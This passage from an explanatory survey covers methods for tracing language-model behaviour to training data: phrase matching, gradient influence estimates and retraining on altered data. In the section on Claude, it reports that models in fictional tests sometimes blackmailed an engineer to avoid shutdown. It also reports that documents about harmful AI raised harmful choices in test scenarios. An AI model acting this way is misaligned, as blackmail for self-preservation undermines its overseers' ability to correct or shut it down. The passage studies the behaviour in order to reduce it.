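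In the second step, the program multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the smallest products. Three tokens that each make up a thousandth of the corpus give a product of 10⁻⁹, while six that each make up a twentieth give about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, so the shorter run ranks as more distinctive. In tests on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search and retrieval took 4.46 seconds.

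Liu and colleagues evaluated whether the documents were on the right topic. An expert scored them from 0 to 3, and the average was 1.90 for the first document and 1.43 for the top five. They then used GPT-4o to score the documents while they adjusted the settings. Its average scores rose from 1.73 to 1.82 for the first document and from 1.28 to 1.50 for the top five. With the final settings, GPT-4o rated 63 per cent of first documents as relevant. These figures may be slightly too high if the program was tuned on the same conversations.

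A document can be on the right topic without the model having learned from it. The ranking favours documents about the same subject, so a match looks more convincing whether or not the document had any effect. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the answer or as evidence that the answer is true.

In one example from the OlmoTrace paper, OLMo solved a competition problem, and OlmoTrace found one line of its calculation in the post-training data. The line works out that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The model may have memorised that line, or it may have learned the formula from many other examples and produced the same line by applying it.

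### Passages that change a prediction

Some influential passages share no distinctive phrase with the output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model's English-to-Chinese translation of a paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog. A method that estimates influence picked out a text about a singer's career that pairs English sentences with Chinese ones.

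Methods of this kind use gradients. The gradient of a text shows how the model's loss on it would change if each parameter changed slightly. If a training step on a passage uses the learning rate *η*, which sets the size of the step, then

change in the loss on the answer ≈ −*η* × (gradient of the answer · gradient of the passage),

where the dot stands for multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the results. A positive sum means that training on the passage makes the answer more likely. One method, TracIn, adds up these estimates over versions of the model saved during training.

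In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared a refined gradient method with ordinary word search. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4 and searched all 365 million passages for the sources of 5,415 facts. They measured a passage's effect by training the finished model on it for one more step and recording the change in the probability of the right answer.

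| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Word search | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gradient method | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

The gradient method was better than word search at finding passages that change the prediction, but worse at finding passages that state the fact. For the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, its top result was about a different man named Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have partly guessed the city from the name.

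An extra step at the end of training does not show which passages originally taught the model a fact, because if the model learned the fact early, another passage may change little. The two kinds of passage also overlapped more in larger and better-trained models, so the gap may be narrower today. *DATE-LM* (2025) alters facts in the training data so that shared words no longer identify the source. On this benchmark, gradient methods did better than word search.

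Their main drawback is the storage they need. For C4, the compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes, about 60 times as much as an infini-gram index at seven bytes per token. The results are also only estimates of what would happen if the training data were different.

### Changing the data and training again

The most direct way to test whether some text causes a behaviour is to train two models whose training data differ only in that text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* to find out whether stories and articles about harmful AI make a model more likely to choose harmful actions.

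They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they used a list of keywords to remove text about AI, which flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, and replaced it with repeats of other documents. For two others, they kept all the data and added artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the data, in which an AI behaves either badly or well.

The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with a harmful and an acceptable option. The added documents dealt with situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option before post-training:

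| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text lowered the share of harmful choices, which is evidence that something in it had contributed to them. Counting documents would not have predicted the effects of adding text. The two added sets each had roughly 2,800 documents per scenario, but one raised the share by 6 points and the other lowered it by 36.

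Timing also mattered. After post-training, the model trained on the good examples throughout chose the harmful option in 13.2 per cent of cases. A model trained on them only in the last 1 per cent of its training, with about a tenth as many tokens, chose it in 15.2 per cent. The model with added bad examples was less harmful after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text, so a later stage can reverse the effect of earlier data.

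Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per dataset, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. A model picking at random would choose the harmful option half the time, so the rates of 45 and 51 per cent could partly reflect random choice. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than carrying out a long task.

### Explaining blackmail by Claude

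In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations: the safety training had accidentally encouraged the blackmail, other post-training had done so, or the safety training had left gaps where the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

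They concluded that the third explanation was largely responsible. Harmful behaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the model were continuing a story about another machine. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Further reinforcement learning lowered rather than raised the rate of harmful behaviour, which is evidence against the first two explanations.

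These experiments support a role for pretraining, but they do not identify the texts responsible. Anthropic went further in a public post, saying it believed the "original source" of the blackmail was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation (quoted in Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). That may well be true, and Tice and colleagues' filtering results make it more plausible. But good stories could reduce blackmail whatever its cause. To test the claim directly, Anthropic would have to remove the evil-AI texts and repeat the pretraining.

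Kutasov and colleagues also found that the number of examples was a poor guide to their effect. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resists a similar temptation reduced the rate of harmful behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in such transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Every transcript in both sets showed the desired behaviour, so counting instances would not have distinguished the two sets.

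A similar experiment on denials of consciousness would take fairly little compute, because the set of example dialogues is so small. A researcher could use string searches to find every dialogue with one of the denial formulas, remove those dialogues and train the OLMo 2 1B base model on the rest. For comparison, the researcher would train a second copy of the model with the same number of dialogues removed at random. If the probability of "feelings" rose equally in both models, the formulas would not be necessary for the change. If it rose only in the second, the dialogues with the formulas would be the cause, although other wording in them could be responsible.
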